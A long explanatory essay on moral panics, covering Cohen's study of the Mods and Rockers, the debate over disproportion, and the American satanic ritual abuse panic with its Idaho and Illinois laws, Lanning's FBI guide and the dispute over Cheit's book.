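# Moral panics, technology policy and the communication of AI risk

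## What is a moral panic?

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm, out of proportion to the harm, about something that people see as a threat to society's values. Sociologists in Britain gave the term its present meaning around 1970, while studying how newspapers, courts and politicians reacted to drug-takers and rowdy teenagers. The term has since spread into journalism and politics, and writers have applied it to fears about comic books, street robbery, AIDS, video games and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

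The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda (2009) explain in *Moral Panics* that people in a moral panic fear and condemn a "folk devil", the person, group or thing they hold responsible for a danger. The word "panic" is a little misleading, because people in a moral panic don't flee. The danger may be imaginary, or real but smaller than people say, and much of the argument about the concept is over how to tell whether a danger has been exaggerated.

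### The Mods and Rockers

The classic case comes from Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which studied the reaction to two British youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. The Mods rode scooters and dressed smartly, and the Rockers rode motorcycles and wore leather. Fighting broke out at Easter 1964 in Clacton, a resort on the Essex coast, and at other resorts over the Whitsun holiday in May. UnHerd's *Britain's forgotten Battle of the Beaches* (2024) quotes headlines including "Beach Terror" and "Charge of the Mods at Margate". According to the teaching site Media Studies, the damage at Easter was a few more broken deckchairs than usual. Reporters blamed the gangs for lost seaside trade, but it was the coldest Easter in eighty years and fewer people wanted to swim. The miniature railway and the putting green had gained customers.

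Cohen built a general sequence from this material, which the media scholar Chas Critcher divides into six steps in *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008). First, people come to see some condition, episode or group as a threat to society's values. The mass media then present it in a stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions against it. Next, in Cohen's words, "socially accredited experts pronounce their diagnoses and solutions". The authorities devise ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Finally, the problem disappears, sinks from view or gets worse. Cohen did not regard this order as inevitable, since a panic can stall or change course at any stage.

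Reporters and editors were mostly responsible for the panic in its early stages. They exaggerated what had happened, turned the words "Mod" and "Rocker" into signs of menace, and predicted further disorder. *Will Mods and Rockers again invade Clacton this Whitsun?*, an Anglia Television report in the East Anglian Film Archive, shows the presenter asking hoteliers and young residents whether they expected more trouble and telling viewers that the police were ready for any emergency. Cohen thought the journalists were following their normal habits rather than conspiring. They looked for disorder and explained it with whatever picture of the offenders was available.

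Moral entrepreneurs, people who campaign to win public support or legislation for a moral concern, pressed for action. Police, magistrates and politicians began to see each local scuffle as evidence of a national problem, and officers used excessive force on the beaches. All of them spoke in the name of public opinion. Experts have an awkward place here because Cohen counted them among the participants. A specialist who explains the folk devil to the newspapers helps sustain the panic, whether or not the explanation is right.

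After the episode, Parliament toughened a drugs bill it was already considering and, as a direct response, introduced a measure on criminal damage. Cohen thought these laws were as much ritual as remedy. He had started from the theory that young people whom the press labelled as warring gangs would come to behave like them, but Critcher notes that this effect proved hard to demonstrate. The pattern in the reaction was much clearer than any change in the Mods and Rockers' behaviour.

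### Telling a panic from other alarm

Cohen described moral panic as a process. In 1994, Goode and Ben-Yehuda listed five criteria for identifying one in the first edition of their book: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. The case Cohen studied meets all five, though it meets some more clearly than others.

Concern means a measurable rise in worry, which might appear in opinion polls, press coverage or lobbying. The headlines of 1964 are evidence of it. Hostility means that people treat the offenders as enemies of respectable society, as they did the Mods and Rockers. Consensus fits the case less well, because agreement was strongest among people with a public platform. David Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, writes that "society's guardians" responded unanimously to the seaside disturbances. But when Cohen talked to members of the public, he found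 people who accepted the newspapers' basic picture and were also sceptical of it.

Disproportion is the gap between the size of a reaction and the size of the harm or risk it responds to, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda made the whole concept depend on it. In this case, the deckchairs and the weather are the evidence of disproportion. Volatility means that the alarm starts suddenly and does not last. The national press discovered the two groups within weeks, and Garland remarks that they now look innocuous.

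Garland thinks the list leaves out two things that were essential for Cohen. One is a moral dimension, the soul-searching that accompanies these episodes. The other is the belief that the bad conduct is a symptom of something wider. Cohen wrote of the Mods and Rockers that "the response was as much to what they stood for as what they did". They stood for a generation that had money and seemed to reject its parents' ideals.

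Garland's example is from London in February 2007, after gunmen had killed five people in a short period, several of them boys in their mid-teens. The prime minister, Tony Blair, asked the country not to treat the deaths as "a metaphor for the state of British society". The opposition politician Alan Duncan did treat them that way. He declared that Britain needed to be "recivilized", and his evidence included its binge drinkers, asthma sufferers, children's allergies and shortage of organ donors. The police commissioner asked for new powers and mandatory prison sentences for young people who carried guns.

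The same example shows how hard disproportion can be to judge. Police figures for murder and gun crime had just fallen, which makes the outcry look excessive. But Garland adds in a footnote that murders had risen over the previous two decades, and that young working-class men were the most frequent victims. It is easier to find a panic using the one-year figure than the twenty-year trend.

### The state, the campaigners and the new medium

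*Policing the Crisis* (1978), by Stuart Hall and colleagues, applied Cohen's idea to national politics. It examined a thirteen-month alarm about "mugging" in Britain in 1972 and 1973 and claimed, controversially, that street robbery had not increased. It focused on how the alarm sustained itself. Police chiefs and judges gave the press their account of the problem, newspapers put it into everyday language, and officials then cited the coverage as evidence of public opinion. Meanwhile, three youths from Birmingham received unusually long sentences for one vicious attack. The book concluded that a panic could win ordinary people's support for a "more than usual" exercise of state control, and it treated the mugging scare as an early step towards a harsher politics of law and order.

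American sociologists have generally traced moral panics to groups below the elite. Goode and Ben-Yehuda gave elites a marginal role and thought the most effective panics combined widespread anxiety with campaigning by middle-class interest groups. Critcher illustrates this approach with the sociologist Joel Best's study of the American alarm about missing children. In 1981 a stranger abducted and murdered a boy, Adam Walsh, in Florida, and his parents became prominent activists. The murder was what later writers call a triggering event, a single shocking incident that turns general worry into a demand for action. Campaigners said that 1.5 million children vanished each year. Congress set up a national system for recording missing persons in 1982 and a national centre for missing children in 1984. Both were in place by the time journalists began attacking the numbers in 1985 and attention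 faded.

Neither approach was designed with technology in mind. The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner addressed this with the term "media panic", for episodes in which people fear a new medium. Journalists in older media both provoke the debate and publish it. The debate is among adults and is mostly about children. Drotner also noticed that participants seldom remember the previous panic, so a medium that alarmed one generation becomes the wholesome alternative for the next. The psychologist Amy Orben has since described technology panics as a repeating cycle.

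The campaign against comic books shows what such a panic could do. According to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, who worked with young offenders, told a convention of psychiatrists in 1948 that comics caused delinquency. Magazines repeated the claim, some towns burned comics in public, and Canada banned the publication of crime comics. Wertham gave evidence to a United States Senate subcommittee in 1954, and publishers adopted a code of standards that year. Although he was the accredited expert of the affair, he had opposed legal bans. In Britain, churches, trade unions, women's organisations and the Communist Party campaigned against horror comics, and Parliament restricted them in 1955. Goode and Ben-Yehuda report that nobody in the British campaign produced any systematic evidence that comics had corrupted anyone.

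### Who decides what is proportionate?

The most damaging criticism concerns disproportion, the feature on which Goode and Ben-Yehuda built the concept. In 1986 the criminologist P. A. J. Waddington disputed Hall and colleagues' reading of the robbery statistics, and also asked by what standard they had judged the public response to mugging excessive. Robbery involves violence and fear, and there is no established measure of how much anger a given number of victims warrants. Simon Watney, who wrote about the press and AIDS, went further in 1987. Watney argued that when sociologists call a reaction disproportionate, they are measuring it against their own picture of the facts rather than the facts themselves, and that power and interest determine which picture prevails.

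Garland answers by separating questions of fact from questions of moral judgement. Researchers can establish, at least approximately, how many robberies took place, how much damage people did, and even how large a risk is. But reasonable people will continue to disagree about how wicked the conduct was. This distinction seems right, and it means that a claim of panic is stronger when it rests on counts than when it rests only on the judgement that other people mind too much.

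Goode (2008) defends the concept more aggressively in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, using the alarm about LSD in the 1960s as a test case. The sociologists Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders had described that alarm as a reasonable response to a real threat. Goode accuses such critics of contradicting themselves by saying that nobody can measure concern against harm, and then that the concern matched the harm. This charge is weaker than it sounds, since a critic may hold the second claim as a fallback in case the first one fails. Goode's evidence supports the argument better. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD more dangerous than the Vietnam war. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a report that the drug damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. A careful refutation in 1971 got far less attention. Alcohol, which can also cause hallucinations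 and which does irreparable harm to unborn children, provoked no comparable outrage at the time.

Goode uses cases like this to identify practical clues that a reaction is disproportionate. Atrocity stories circulate that turn out to be false. People cite rare bad outcomes as though they were typical, and nobody checks. Politicians propose suspending ordinary constitutional guarantees. Words such as "epidemic", "plague" and "unprecedented" become more common. False stories and unequal treatment of similar harms are evidence about the facts, but dramatic language is a weak clue because people would also use it to describe a threat that really was severe.

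Jock Young, who may have been the first to use the phrase "moral panic" in print, offered a different defence. He told Garland that analysts should see the reaction as proportionate to people's underlying anxieties, not to the conduct they condemn. The criminologist Paul Rock objects that analysts need evidence of those anxieties too, and often supply none.

### Plural media and future dangers

Other critics accept that Cohen described 1964 correctly but doubt that the description still fits. Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton argued in 1995 that the old model assumed a single national press and a society that reacted uniformly. By then there were youth magazines, rival experts and pressure groups ready to speak for the supposed folk devils. McRobbie and Thornton also found that producers of acid house records did their best to provoke a panic about the drug ecstasy at raves, because the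 outrage gave them free publicity.

Garland partly agrees. He thinks many episodes now look more like American "culture wars", in which groups of roughly comparable strength attack each other's way of life, and that fully shared panics have become less common. Goode and Ben-Yehuda reply that most panics were never universal and usually alarm some sections of society while leaving others puzzled by the reaction. This defends the concept by loosening one of its five criteria, and if alarm within any faction is enough, it becomes harder to tell a panic from an ordinary political campaign. Critcher argues more modestly that Cohen's model is a starting point for studying a case, and that a poor match with one case does not refute it.

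Sheldon Ungar's objection bears most directly on technology. Ungar drew on the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who held that modern societies are increasingly preoccupied with dangers of their own making, such as nuclear accidents and pollution. In a review, Ungar (1999) pointed to two differences between these dangers and moral panics. Companies and government agencies pass the blame for them to one another like a "hot potato", whereas in a moral panic it settles on powerless outsiders. Many of the dangers also lie in the future, which in Ungar's view removes the question of disproportion. Nobody can count the casualties of an accident that has not happened in the way Cohen could count the broken deckchairs at Clacton, and the same difficulty applies to the gravest warnings about AI. In a longer article, Ungar (2001) added that such disputes set various interest groups against one another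 over scientific claims that are very hard to settle.

The sociologist Sean Hier replied in 2003 that the two kinds of alarm are more alike than Ungar allowed, and that a society anxious about risk would probably produce more moral panics. Garland also thinks Ungar draws the line too sharply. People may begin by worrying about a danger to health and end by condemning the way others live, and then there is little difference between the two kinds of alarm. Garland's view that researchers can sometimes measure a risk suggests that we can still judge whether alarm about a future harm is disproportionate by comparing it with the best available estimate, though this is harder. Experts who disagree widely about the estimate will disagree as widely about whether the alarm is a moral panic.

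Defenders of the concept disagree about folk devils. Goode finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without one. By that test, a scare about a purely technical fault is not a moral panic, however exaggerated, because nobody is vilified. They also disagree about whether a powerful group can be a folk devil. *The Idea of Moral Panic*, by David, Rohloff and colleagues, describes the dispute over the bankers whom the public blamed for the 2008 financial crisis. Critcher argues that people so deeply embedded in the economic order cannot remain folk devils for long. Cohen was willing to count corporate wrongdoers as folk devils. He also came to think that there could be "good" moral panics, about pollution or state crimes for example, but Critcher considers the phrase a contradiction in terms.

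### A label for other people

Almost nobody sincerely says "we are having a moral panic." Garland points out that outsiders apply the term, and that it implies the people concerned are overreacting. The term developed among young sociologists in the 1960s, who were often closer in outlook to drug-takers than to the police, and it retains some of their attitude. People now use it in public debate to make a claim seem less serious, and they can do so without having examined the claim.

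Scholars are selective about where they apply the term "moral panic". Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a journalist interviewed three specialists, Joel Best, Erich Goode and Philip Jenkins. They acknowledged that the American reaction fitted the model in most respects but declined to call it a moral panic, partly because nobody yet knew how great the danger was. Garland suspects that tact mattered more, since the term would have sounded like an insult to the dead. Within six years, as feelings cooled, other writers were using the term freely.

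Jenkins had already learned that the label can be misapplied. After a decade of arguing that various social menaces were overblown, he set out to write a book debunking the claim that child pornography on the internet was a major problem. "I was wrong," he wrote in *Beyond Tolerance* (2001). There was a great deal of the material, much of it worse than most people could imagine, and Jenkins ended up trying to raise concern about a problem the public had neglected. Garland takes this as a sign of how far what counts as a panic depends on the analyst's own moral judgement. It also shows that evidence can correct that judgement, since Jenkins changed his mind when he investigated.

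Cohen spent much of his later career studying the opposite failure, which he called denial. For example, a government may say that nothing happened, that what happened was not what it seems, or that it was justified. Garland places denial and moral panic at opposite ends of one scale. He observes that sociologists have studied both ends closely but have not yet developed a term for a reaction that is about right.

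## How did fear of satanic cults become law, and what did it do to real abuse cases?

Americans went from denying child sexual abuse to panicking about it in little more than a decade. Lanning (1992), an FBI agent who had specialised in these crimes since 1981, describes the change in *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse*. In the 1950s and 1960s, public warnings were about strangers who offered sweets to little girls on their way home from school. The women's movement of the 1970s made people aware that most abusers were relatives or others whom the child knew. Many found that hard to accept, and by the early 1980s attention had returned to strangers, now as kidnappers. Attention then moved to satanists, and Lanning noticed that many campaigners who had blamed paedophiles for snatching 50,000 children a year now blamed satanists for the same number.

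### From a memoir to a preschool

Many of the details came from *Michelle Remembers* (1980), in which the Canadian therapist Lawrence Pazder and a former patient, Michelle Smith, presented what they said were Smith's memories of childhood abuse by murderous satanists. Critics soon challenged the story, but the book became a best seller, and Yuhas (2021) reports in *It's Time to Revisit the Satanic Panic* that some social workers and police officers used it as a training text. The sociologist Mary deYoung told Yuhas that the book reached a country full of anxious parents. More mothers were going out to work, good day care was scarce, and the religious right was stressing the importance of the nuclear family. The book also gave readers someone outside the home to fear, when evidence increasingly suggested that abuse was happening inside it.

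In the summer of 1983, a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, accused an employee of the McMartin Preschool of abusing her son. The police wrote to about 200 families, described the alleged crimes and asked parents to question their children. Therapists then interviewed hundreds of pupils for hours at a time, often asking leading questions.

The allegations became satanic only gradually. Richard Beck, who wrote a history of the panic, told Yuhas that the claims first became "weird or elaborate", often during the interviews, and later turned into full satanism. Children eventually described a "goatman", animal sacrifices and a school employee who could fly. Hodges and Ulsperger's *A Historical and Theoretical Look at Ritual Abuse Laws Part II* quotes a 1986 *Penthouse* article, which presented as proof the claim that all 389 former pupils interviewed had described sexual abuse. A unanimous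 result is at least as likely to mean that something was wrong with the questions.

Kee MacFarlane, one of the McMartin interviewers, told a congressional hearing in 1984 about "an organized operation of child predators designed to prevent detection". Nobody at the hearing challenged this, according to *The Witch Hunt Narrative*, a polemic from the National Center for Reason and Justice, which campaigns for people it considers wrongly convicted. An accredited expert was alleging a conspiracy, and the claim was hard to test because an operation designed to prevent detection would explain any lack of evidence.

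Six teachers and the school's founder appeared in court in 1984, and by 1986 they faced more than 100 counts of molestation and conspiracy. That year prosecutors dropped the charges against five of them, citing weak evidence. In 1990 a jury acquitted the other two on some charges and could not agree on the rest. Jurors said they could not tell from the children's evidence what had happened. A second jury also failed to reach a verdict on the remaining charges, and the state gave up after spending $15 million. One former pupil, Kyle Zirpolo, later said he had lied because he thought he would not get out of the room until he told the adults what they wanted to hear. Prosecutors elsewhere started dozens of similar cases. Yuhas puts the total at nearly 200 people charged and dozens convicted, many of whom eventually went free.

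### Teaching the police to look for cults

Few police officers had any experience of such allegations, so seminars sprang up to explain them. A typical conference lasted one to three days, and the same speakers appeared at many of them. Lanning describes a programme that ran from the history of witchcraft through vandalism, teenage suicide and animal mutilation to human sacrifice. Some speakers also alleged a "Big Conspiracy" in which satanists were behind Hitler, Watergate and abortion. Speakers grouped all these topics under the word "satanism". Officers could see the symbols on record sleeves and the damage in cemeteries for themselves, which made the rest of the programme seem equally well documented.

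Heavy metal music and Dungeons and Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game, were commonly linked to satanism, and television spread the association. In May 1985 the news programme *20/20* linked rock music to devil worship and played backward messages from pop songs. The reporter said only near the end that any connection between crime and satanic cults was still speculative. Three years later, a Geraldo Rivera special on the subject reached almost 20 million homes. The band Judas Priest had to defend a lawsuit over the claim that subliminal messages on its records had incited two teenagers to suicide. The psychologist Anthony Pratkanis, a witness for the defence, complained that the argument over hidden messages had drawn attention away from the boys' actual troubles, which included drugs, violence at home and unemployment.

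Lanning took a similar view of teenagers and the occult. Most teenagers who played games or listened to music associated with the occult committed no significant crimes. Among the few who did, he thought the interest in Satan was usually a symptom of other problems. He also thought hysterical warnings would attract more teenagers to the occult.

Much of the teaching material came from religious organisations, press cuttings and tabloid television. Officers who would normally have laughed at such sources accepted them on this subject, and Lanning argues that they interpreted the claims through their own religious beliefs. Lists of satanic holidays ranged from eight dates to 110. One book, recommended in training material as a serious reference, listed yoga, judo and vegetarianism as doorways to satanic power. At a national conference on child abuse, Lanning watched more than a hundred people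 copy down a list of 29 symptoms of satanic abuse in preschool children. One was a preoccupation with urine and faeces, which is common in four-year-olds.

People also made money from the subject. Larry Jones, a police lieutenant in Boise, Idaho, first attended a course on cult crime in 1986, taught by mental health experts. He later founded the Cult Crime Impact Network, which trained police departments and communities for a fee, and within a few years his newsletter had more than 2,000 subscribers. Jones, a moral entrepreneur, calls ritual abuse "pandemic" in Christianity Today's *Ritual Killings Have Satanic Overtones*. The same article quotes a more cautious specialist, the San Francisco officer Sandi Gallant, who believed that such abuse happened around the country but not on a large scale.

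By 1989 the fear was widespread. In a telephone survey of 1,000 Texans that year, nearly 80% said that satanism worried them and that it had become more common in the past five years. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported this poll and also described how residents of Jamestown, New York, armed themselves with clubs and searched the woods for satanists, though there were none there.

### Five months in Idaho

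In November 1989 the body of an infant, burned and in pieces, turned up at a dump near Rupert, a small town in southern Idaho. People called the infant Baby X. One rumour was that the baby had died of pneumonia, its frightened parents had abandoned the body and wild animals had mutilated it. A more popular rumour was that black-robed satanists who roamed the woods sacrificing children had killed the baby.

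Hodges and Ulsperger, two sociologists who reconstructed the affair from books, articles and published interviews, think an alliance between clergy and clinicians was decisive. Rupert was rural and devout, and many residents found it plausible when ministers blamed the death on Satan's followers. Some mental health professionals reached the same conclusion because they believed patients who recovered memories of ritual abuse under hypnosis. They diagnosed the resulting personality disorders from the standard manual, and their support made a religious explanation look scientific. Several also trained police, prosecutors and politicians. This had an unintended effect, because residents who heard that experts could recognise ritual abuse concluded that officials who had not found any must be incompetent.

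Local and national reporters covered protests by Christian groups. In March 1990 a nine-year-old boy in California whose family came from Rupert told interviewers that he had seen babies mutilated and burned. The press called him Timothy. The Idaho legislature unanimously passed House Bill 817, on the ritualised abuse of children, and Governor Cecil Andrus signed it on 3 April 1990. That month's issue of Jones's newsletter celebrated the law and gave readers step-by-step instructions for getting a similar law passed in their own states.

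The sociologists count three triggering events: the discovery of the body, Timothy's interviews, and a series of articles by a local reporter, Chris Clark, who had met the police chief, the coroner, a Nazarene minister and a school official to discuss Timothy's drawings. But Associated Press (1991) described the drawings as a recent discovery in November 1991, so Clark's articles probably appeared long after the governor had signed the bill. They fit better with the events of that month, when the local ministers' association held a vigil in Rupert for victims of satanic abuse and as many as 500 people came. Nineteen months after the law passed, the vigil's organisers were petitioning Andrus to investigate the death that had prompted it. County officials said that Timothy could not give any legal evidence.

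### The wording and the copies

Idaho Code's *Ritualized Abuse of a Child* (1990) makes it a felony to do certain things to a child, or in a child's presence, "as part of a ceremony, rite or any similar observance". These include torturing, mutilating or sacrificing a warm-blooded animal or a human being, "actually or in simulation"; forcing drugs on someone to dull their memory of a crime; making someone consume blood, flesh or excrement; and putting a child in a coffin or open grave with human remains. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment (FindLaw, *Ritualized abuse of a child*, 2024), and the section is still in the 2025 edition of the state code (Justia, *Children and Vulnerable Adults*, 2025). Killing people and drugging children were already crimes in Idaho. The new elements were the ceremony and the simulation, and the list of acts closely resembles the stories alleged survivors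 were telling.

Illinois copied the text almost word for word. Its law, Public Act 87-1167, took effect on 1 January 1993 (State of Illinois, 1993). The current version, in Illinois General Assembly's *Ritualized abuse of a child*, also covers a mock marriage to "any force or deity" followed by sexual contact. A second conviction can bring life imprisonment. Because ordinary religion also has ceremonies, the legislators added exceptions for male circumcision and for eating animal flesh or blood during a religious service. They also exempted farming, hunting and approved research.

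In April 1991 the Los Angeles Times listed Illinois, Louisiana, Idaho and Texas as states that had outlawed violence during religious rituals. But Illinois's *Public Act 90-0088 of the 90th General Assembly* names Public Act 87-1167 as the source of the section on children, so the newspaper was probably referring to an earlier, separate Illinois offence. California's law is harder to date. Hodges and Ulsperger describe its language as similar to Idaho's and put it last in a chronology that ends in 1993.

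In his guide for investigators, dated January 1992, Lanning criticised the "few states" that had already passed such laws. Idaho's law was already in place. The Illinois law on children took effect almost a year after the guide appeared, and California's law also seems to have come later. Lawmakers in those two states could have read the guide before they voted and seen that the FBI's leading specialist on the subject strongly opposed such laws.

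### What investigators found

Lanning's guide, often called an FBI report, is a monograph by one agent. It draws on several hundred cases that police forces, prosecutors and therapists had consulted him about since 1983. He says he tended to believe the first stories but began to doubt them as they multiplied. Eventually, hundreds of people were accusing thousands of offenders of abusing or murdering tens of thousands of victims.

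Police had not found a murder victim's body in any of these cases, even after major excavations where witnesses said the bodies were. They had also found no traces of a bloody killing, which are harder to get rid of than a corpse. Witnesses said that cult members had filmed the ceremonies, but American police, who had seized large amounts of child pornography, had never found such a film. Believers attributed the lack of evidence to portable ovens, double-decker graves and the power of Satan, among other things.

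The numbers were also wrong. The United States had about 23,000 murders a year, and people who believed in the mass sacrifices claimed that satanists secretly committed more than twice that many in addition. A national study in 1990 had estimated that between 43 and 147 children a year died in abductions by strangers. Lanning thought human nature made the theory even less likely, because conspirators quarrel, brag and inform on one another, and a group that killed and ate people for years would have produced a defector.

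Believers thought their best evidence was that people who had never met told similar stories. Lanning replied that people who say aliens have abducted them also give matching descriptions. Books, television, therapy groups and the seminars had spread the same details. In one case, experts on satanic crime vouched for a woman posing as a deaf and mute girl of 15 who had escaped from a cult. Detectives found that she was 27 and could hear and speak, and that in mental hospitals she had read the same books as the experts.

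Lanning wrote that he could not identify "even one documented satanic murder in the United States", which he defined narrowly as a killing by at least two people who planned it rationally and whose main motive was to carry out a prescribed satanic ritual. He accepted that some murderers had dabbled in the occult, and that a molester might use robes and symbols to frighten a child or to make the child's account sound absurd. He argued that those who said a cult existed had to prove it, and that eight years of investigation had produced little or no evidence, though he did not claim to have proved that none existed.

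The National Center on Child Abuse and Neglect, a federal agency, then funded a much larger study by the psychologist Gail Goodman and colleagues of how common such allegations were and what evidence there was for them. Between 1989 and 1993, they surveyed thousands of health professionals, district attorneys, police departments and social service agencies across the country, at a cost of over $400,000. Respondents reported roughly 12,000 accusations of sexual abuse by groups carrying out satanic rituals, none of which investigators had been able to substantiate.

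The 12,000 accusations were probably not 12,000 separate events. Of the clinicians surveyed, 31% had seen at least one case of ritual or religion-related abuse, while some said they had seen hundreds, so a small number of believers may account for much of the total. The survey also depended on what respondents knew and chose to report. Even so, it covered the agencies most likely to hold any evidence of an organised cult. Together with Lanning's case files, it is about as strong a negative finding as one could hope for on this kind of question.

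A Utah task force on ritual abuse reached a different conclusion. The governor's office set it up in 1990 under Noemi Mattis, a psychologist who believed the memories that patients recovered in therapy. Its report came out in 1992, the same year as Lanning's guide. The report, quoted in Cold podcast's *Bonus 1*, described "generational" cults whose members might openly practise a respected religion and keep their other worship secret.

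### The cost to real victims

Lanning worried most that child molesters were escaping punishment. He believed, from his impression of his cases rather than a count, that most people who alleged ritual abuse had suffered some kind of abuse or trauma. He also described how a sound case could collapse. A young child says something true about an adult. Parents, therapists and detectives question the child repeatedly, reward each new detail and compare notes, and the account comes to include murders and cannibalism. The defence then shows that the murders never happened, and the jury has no way to tell which parts of the child's story to believe.

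Lanning said that "overzealous intervenors", most of whom meant well, had to accept some of the blame for failed prosecutions where abuse really had occurred. This was the least popular of his explanations. In one case, officers with a search warrant took only the satanic paraphernalia and left behind objects that would have corroborated the victims' accounts. Some of the specialists who trained police in satanic crime ended up working for the defence. Proving that a defendant worshipped Satan could also help him, because evidence that he molested a child in order to summon spirits might support an insanity plea. This was one reason Lanning opposed the ritual abuse statutes. He also thought the law should treat an assault on a child the same way whatever the attacker's religion.

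Careful investigation sometimes restored a child's credibility by finding an ordinary explanation for a claim that sounded impossible. One child said that someone had walked through a wall, and the wall turned out to be unfinished, with gaps between the studs. The child had no other way to describe what had happened. An investigator who believed in supernatural powers or dismissed the whole account would have missed this explanation.

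The case of Timothy, the boy in Idaho, shows how easily an ordinary question about a child's welfare could be lost. After the *Los Angeles Times* published a long article on Rupert by Barry Siegel, Noel Croft, the school official who had met the reporter, wrote to the paper. In the letter, *Rupert and Rituals*, Croft complained that the dispute over whether Timothy had witnessed Baby X's death had obscured his needs as a victim of continuing abuse. Croft believed that someone had injured the boy to stop him talking, felt guilty about having tried to help, and hoped for a time when "society learns to believe children rather than waiting for 'hard' evidence". Siegel replied that Croft had also spoken at length about satanic activity in the area, some of it involving local officials. If someone was hurting Timothy, it did not help that Croft had tied his case to a conspiracy that nobody could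 prove.

Some of the accused were victims too. Three Arkansas teenagers, known as the West Memphis Three, spent almost twenty years in prison for murders that prosecutors presented as a satanic sacrifice.

### Was there a witch hunt?

In the 1990s journalists, defence lawyers and psychologists turned against the prosecutions. *Satan's Silence* (1995), by the journalist Debbie Nathan and the lawyer Michael Snedeker, called them a modern witch hunt, and that became the usual account. Ross Cheit, a political scientist at Brown University, thinks that account is mostly wrong. He spent fifteen years on the question, with the help of 80 student researchers, and published *The Witch-Hunt Narrative* in 2014. According to an admiring review (Whittier, 2016), he went back to trial transcripts, police logs, medical records and interview tapes, and drew up a timeline for each child showing who had said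 what, to whom and when.

The timelines led Cheit to conclude that most of the notorious cases began with a believable report of abuse. In some, poor interviewing then drew in other children and suspects, so that one person faced credible charges while several others faced unjustified ones. Cheit thinks that one McMartin defendant was guilty and that prosecutors falsely charged the rest. He considers the evidence of guilt substantial or very strong in two other famous cases, those of Kelly Michaels in New Jersey and the Country Walk day care business in Florida. Cheit also checked the lists of supposed witch hunts. The Daily Beast's *How the Witch Hunt Myth Undermined American Justice* identifies an important one, a list of 36 cases published by a Memphis newspaper in 1988, which Nathan relied on. Whittier reports that some of the cases on such lists had never led to an arrest, had nothing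 to do with day care or contained no satanic element.

Cheit also argues that psychologists used distorted versions of these cases to persuade courts that young children are highly suggestible. Defence experts now say so even where there is plenty of corroboration, and in his view prosecutors therefore bring fewer cases of every kind of child sexual abuse. Curcio-Alexander and Weiss (2015) agree in *The Witch-Hunt Narrative*, a review in a psychiatry journal, and warn that children without legal protection become "sitting ducks".

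NCRJ, whose board includes Nathan and Snedeker, replied with a list of alleged errors, much of it about medical evidence. The first McMartin child had symptoms that doctors took for signs of rape, but swabs found bacteria that are now known to cause a similar-looking skin infection in small boys. In the Country Walk case, the main physical evidence was a positive test for gonorrhoea in a child's throat, and later research found that the test could give false positives. In Texas, Frances and Daniel Keller went to prison partly on the evidence of an emergency room doctor, Michael Mouw. Mouw publicly withdrew his finding in 2009 and twice more in 2013, and a court overturned the convictions after the couple had served 21 years. NCRJ accuses Cheit of leaving out the retractions.

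The psychologist James Wood, Nathan and others continued the criticism in a journal. In *A Response to Articles and Commentaries on The Witch-Hunt Narrative*, Cheit (2017) conceded only one error. He called the Keller doctor's retraction "dubious and incomplete", and said the evidence in the Country Walk case was overwhelming. He accused Wood and Nathan of stretching the term "ritual abuse" and of promoting "mythical numbers" of false convictions.

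Cheit denies that there was a national panic. NCRJ answers with a survey in which more than a quarter of prosecutors had handled a case with elements of ritual abuse, and with a study by the sociologist David Finkelhor and colleagues that found 270 substantiated cases of sexual abuse in day care over three years. Curcio-Alexander and Weiss cite the same study for the opposite purpose. They say it estimated 500 to 550 alleged cases and found only 21% of the allegations substantiated. That would mean about 115 substantiated cases rather than 270, so at least one of the two accounts must be wrong.

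Still, the two camps disagree about less than their tone suggests. Neither thinks that a satanic cult operated at McMartin, and both think that most of the defendants there were innocent. They disagree about one man and the first few children. Cheit accepts that many of the ritual abuse charges were fabricated and that some people were terribly and wrongfully convicted. His book is good evidence that not every case began from nothing, but it does not support the cult theory.

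His claim about lasting harm to children's testimony is plausible but harder to establish. American courts distrusted child witnesses long before 1983, and many states required corroboration of a child victim's testimony until reformers succeeded in the 1970s. *Wrongful Acquittals of Sexual Abuse* gives other reasons why juries disbelieve children. Prosecutors struggle to explain why a child went along with abuse or kept quiet about it, and lawyers press children for dates and numbers that they cannot give. If the cases of the 1980s made such doubts worse, the people who added allegations of cannibalism and flying teachers deserve at least as much blame as those who later drew attention to them. Lanning warned in 1992 that the controversy would "fuel the backlash against the validity and reality of child sexual abuse".

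### Clinicians after the panic

Clinicians had been the recognized experts in these cases. Prosecutors used to tell Lanning that an expert would stake their professional reputation on the victims telling the truth. When he asked how many cases of this sort the expert had handled before, the answer was always none. Later, experts appeared who had special training in identifying satanic abuse. At the Kellers' trial in 1992, the psychologist Randy Noblitt testified that such abuse was real and widespread and that the children showed signs of it.

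Press coverage changed quickly. In 1993 a man sued Cardinal Joseph Bernardin of Chicago, accusing him of sexual abuse, and several months later he withdrew the suit, saying he could not trust his memory. "Newsrooms turned on ..." Jason Berry writes in the Daily Beast article, and *Time* put Freud on its cover as a puzzle coming apart. According to Psychotherapy Networker's *Who Do You Trust?* (2015), McMartin caused more controversy among mental health professionals than any other news story in forty years.

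The public was slower to stop believing in satanic abuse. In a 1994 *Redbook* survey of 500 people, 70% believed that at least some of those who claimed abuse by satanic cults were telling the truth, and 32% thought the police were ignoring the evidence. The believers lost standing, but sceptical experts also faced attacks on their credibility. Some believers accused Lanning of being a satanist who had infiltrated the FBI. Two decades later, Curcio-Alexander and Weiss accused Stephen Ceci and Maggie Bruck, the best-known researchers on children's suggestibility, of obscuring evidence of abuse. They also complained that one of Michaels's lawyers had helped write a brief that Ceci and Bruck had presented to the court as independent science.

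### Changing how adults question children

The most useful result of the cases was a better way to interview children. John Myers, a law professor who represents abused children, told Yuhas that in the early 1980s "nobody had thought about proper forensic interviews". Investigators had mostly handled cases involving one child and one relative, but at McMartin they were questioning hundreds of children whose parents all knew one another.

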